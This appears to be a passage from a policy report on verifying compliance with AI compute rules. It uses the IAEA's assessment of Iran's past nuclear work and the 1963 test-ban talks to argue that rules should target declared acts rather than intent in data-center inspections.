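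Scher notes that the convention supplements measurement by letting inspectors interview staff and examine records. Any member state can also request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, though no state has ever requested one.

### Iran's past nuclear work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to judge the purpose of technical work in Iran. From 2002 it became increasingly concerned that organizations with military links were doing undisclosed nuclear work, including on a missile warhead. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) covers 12 areas of that work, and the evidence varied greatly between them.

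| Subject | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Inventory measurements and a visit to a uranium mine | Any unrecorded material was within the margin of error |
| A building at the Parchin military site | Satellite images and environmental samples | The evidence did not support Iran's account of what the building was for |
| Fast detonators | Iran's explanations, documents and a video, checked against other information | They had features relevant to a nuclear weapon, but also growing civilian and conventional military uses |
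| Computer modeling | Information from member states, published papers and a doctoral thesis | Iran modeled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009 |
| Management | Information about organizations, much of which Iran confirmed | Before the end of 2003, Iran had a structure suited to coordinating such work |

In 2011, inspectors found that several kilograms of natural uranium might be missing from a laboratory's accounts. The IAEA reassessed the discrepancy in 2014 and concluded that it was within the uncertainty of its measurements. This finding put a limit on how much material a weapons program could have had, but did not show whether such a program existed.

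At Parchin, measurements counted against Iran's explanation of a building's purpose but did not prove that Iran had tested warhead components there. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large cylinder in the building in 2000, which could have contained explosive tests of such components. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The IAEA analyzed samples from the site and did not detect the compounds that long-term storage would have left. Satellite images supported the claim that a large cylindrical object was there in the summer of 2000. But the cylinder was gone when the IAEA's director general entered the building in 2015, and the samples contained only two particles of processed uranium, too few to indicate work with nuclear material. Satellite images also showed that five other structures had been demolished and the ground around them scraped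 since the IAEA first asked for access in 2012.

To judge why Iran had developed the detonators, the IAEA checked Iran's explanations against the dates of the work. Iran said it wanted to prevent accidents with explosives and listed five. The IAEA found that these accidents did not fit the period of the work and were unrelated to it. Iran then listed six more from the right period, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. It also said its oil industry needed such detonators, but by its own account that need arose around 2007, about five years after the main development work began. Testing the detonators' speed could not have exposed these weaknesses in Iran's explanations.

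The assessment's finding about computer modeling is the closest precedent for a data center, and it cites no measurement of any computer. The IAEA relied on what member states told it, and noted that some of the wording and parameters in the modeling studies matched papers that Iranians had published openly. Iran denied that anyone there had modeled a nuclear device. Some of the calculations had no known use other than for a nuclear device, so their content was strong evidence of their purpose, but others could equally have served conventional weapons. Readers cannot check this finding fully, because much of the information from member states is secret.

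Purchasing records gave mixed evidence. Iran had bought equipment through companies with no direct link to its atomic agency or defense ministry, which hid the final user. Iran confirmed that it had asked about a special high-speed camera, but said that the camera was for a conventional purpose and that it had never bought one.

Evidence about organizations linked the separate activities. The IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out a range of activities "relevant to" a nuclear explosive device as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and that these had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills. Even after 13 years of concern, and with access to documents, sites and Iranian experts, the IAEA did not state what Iran's leaders had meant to do.

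### Rules about acts

Rules can avoid the problem of intent by not mentioning it. The IAEA's routine inspections already work this way. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes their formal objective, which is to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, the phrase "for purposes unknown" means the agency does not have to find out what a state did with the missing material. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

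The IAEA (2025) also found Iran in breach of its obligations without deciding what Iran intended. On June 12, its board ruled that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities were themselves non-compliance. The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards*, 2025).

A similar rule for data centers would require operators to declare all their work and treat a false or missing declaration as a breach. Kimpson points out that abnormal behavior is hard to detect when permitted behavior is open-ended, and that requiring operators to declare everything limits it to what they declared. An alarm for undeclared work would then be direct evidence of a breach. Kimpson's detection rate of 99.9% and false-alarm rate of 0.6% on declared decode, both from one GPU, give a likelihood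 ratio of about 167. If 10% of windows contained undeclared training and the rest were declared decode, about 95% of flagged windows would contain training. The same alarm would be much weaker evidence about whether the operator meant harm.

Rules about acts also make violations harder to excuse. Scher proposes that high-risk organizations register their research plans in advance. If banned research then took place, either the authorities had wrongly approved it or someone had evaded registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation. Organizations could also have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way. US law requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher expects such statements to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent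 adversary.

An operator might refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest making refusal a procedural violation and presuming, as in nuclear non-proliferation, that the operator is hiding a substantive one. For ambiguous findings, they list responses of increasing severity, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty. Gradual responses matter because people can break rules about acts by mistake.

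### Harmful uses outside such rules

A verifier may be able to use physical evidence to check a declaration that only has to name the model and the type of workload. But an operator who truthfully declares "inference on model X" can use the answers to plan a cyberattack without breaking the rule. If the declaration must also state the end use, lying about the attack is a breach, but hardware measurements cannot expose the lie. The verifier still needs documents, witnesses or the text of the requests.

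Small-scale harmful work also escapes rules that apply only above a certain amount of computation. Baker and colleagues think rules could limit military AI by restricting training data, such as data about weapons, but they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks. A third gap is that a developer can declare a training run accurately and a customer can still find a harmful use for the model a year later.

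Intent is also easier to infer from nuclear material than from chips. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so there are serious grounds to suspect a state that cannot account for 25 kilograms of it. Cankaya and colleagues describe computing power as far more dual-use than fissile material, or even the tools for making DNA. Most unexplained computation is probably harmless, so a rule that punishes all of it will mostly punish harmless users. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that nuclear inspectors have never had to check how someone uses software, so there is no tested procedure to copy.

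Supporters of act-based rules mostly accept these gaps. Scher and Thiergart use large training runs as a proxy for risk. They would ideally ban dangerous AI development itself, but they consider this unworkable while people understand the dangers so poorly. Daley likewise calls a limit on training computation a "feasible warning indicator, not capability itself".

Governments have made this kind of trade before. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so they needed inspections. Daley recounts that the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, and both countries went on to conduct hundreds.
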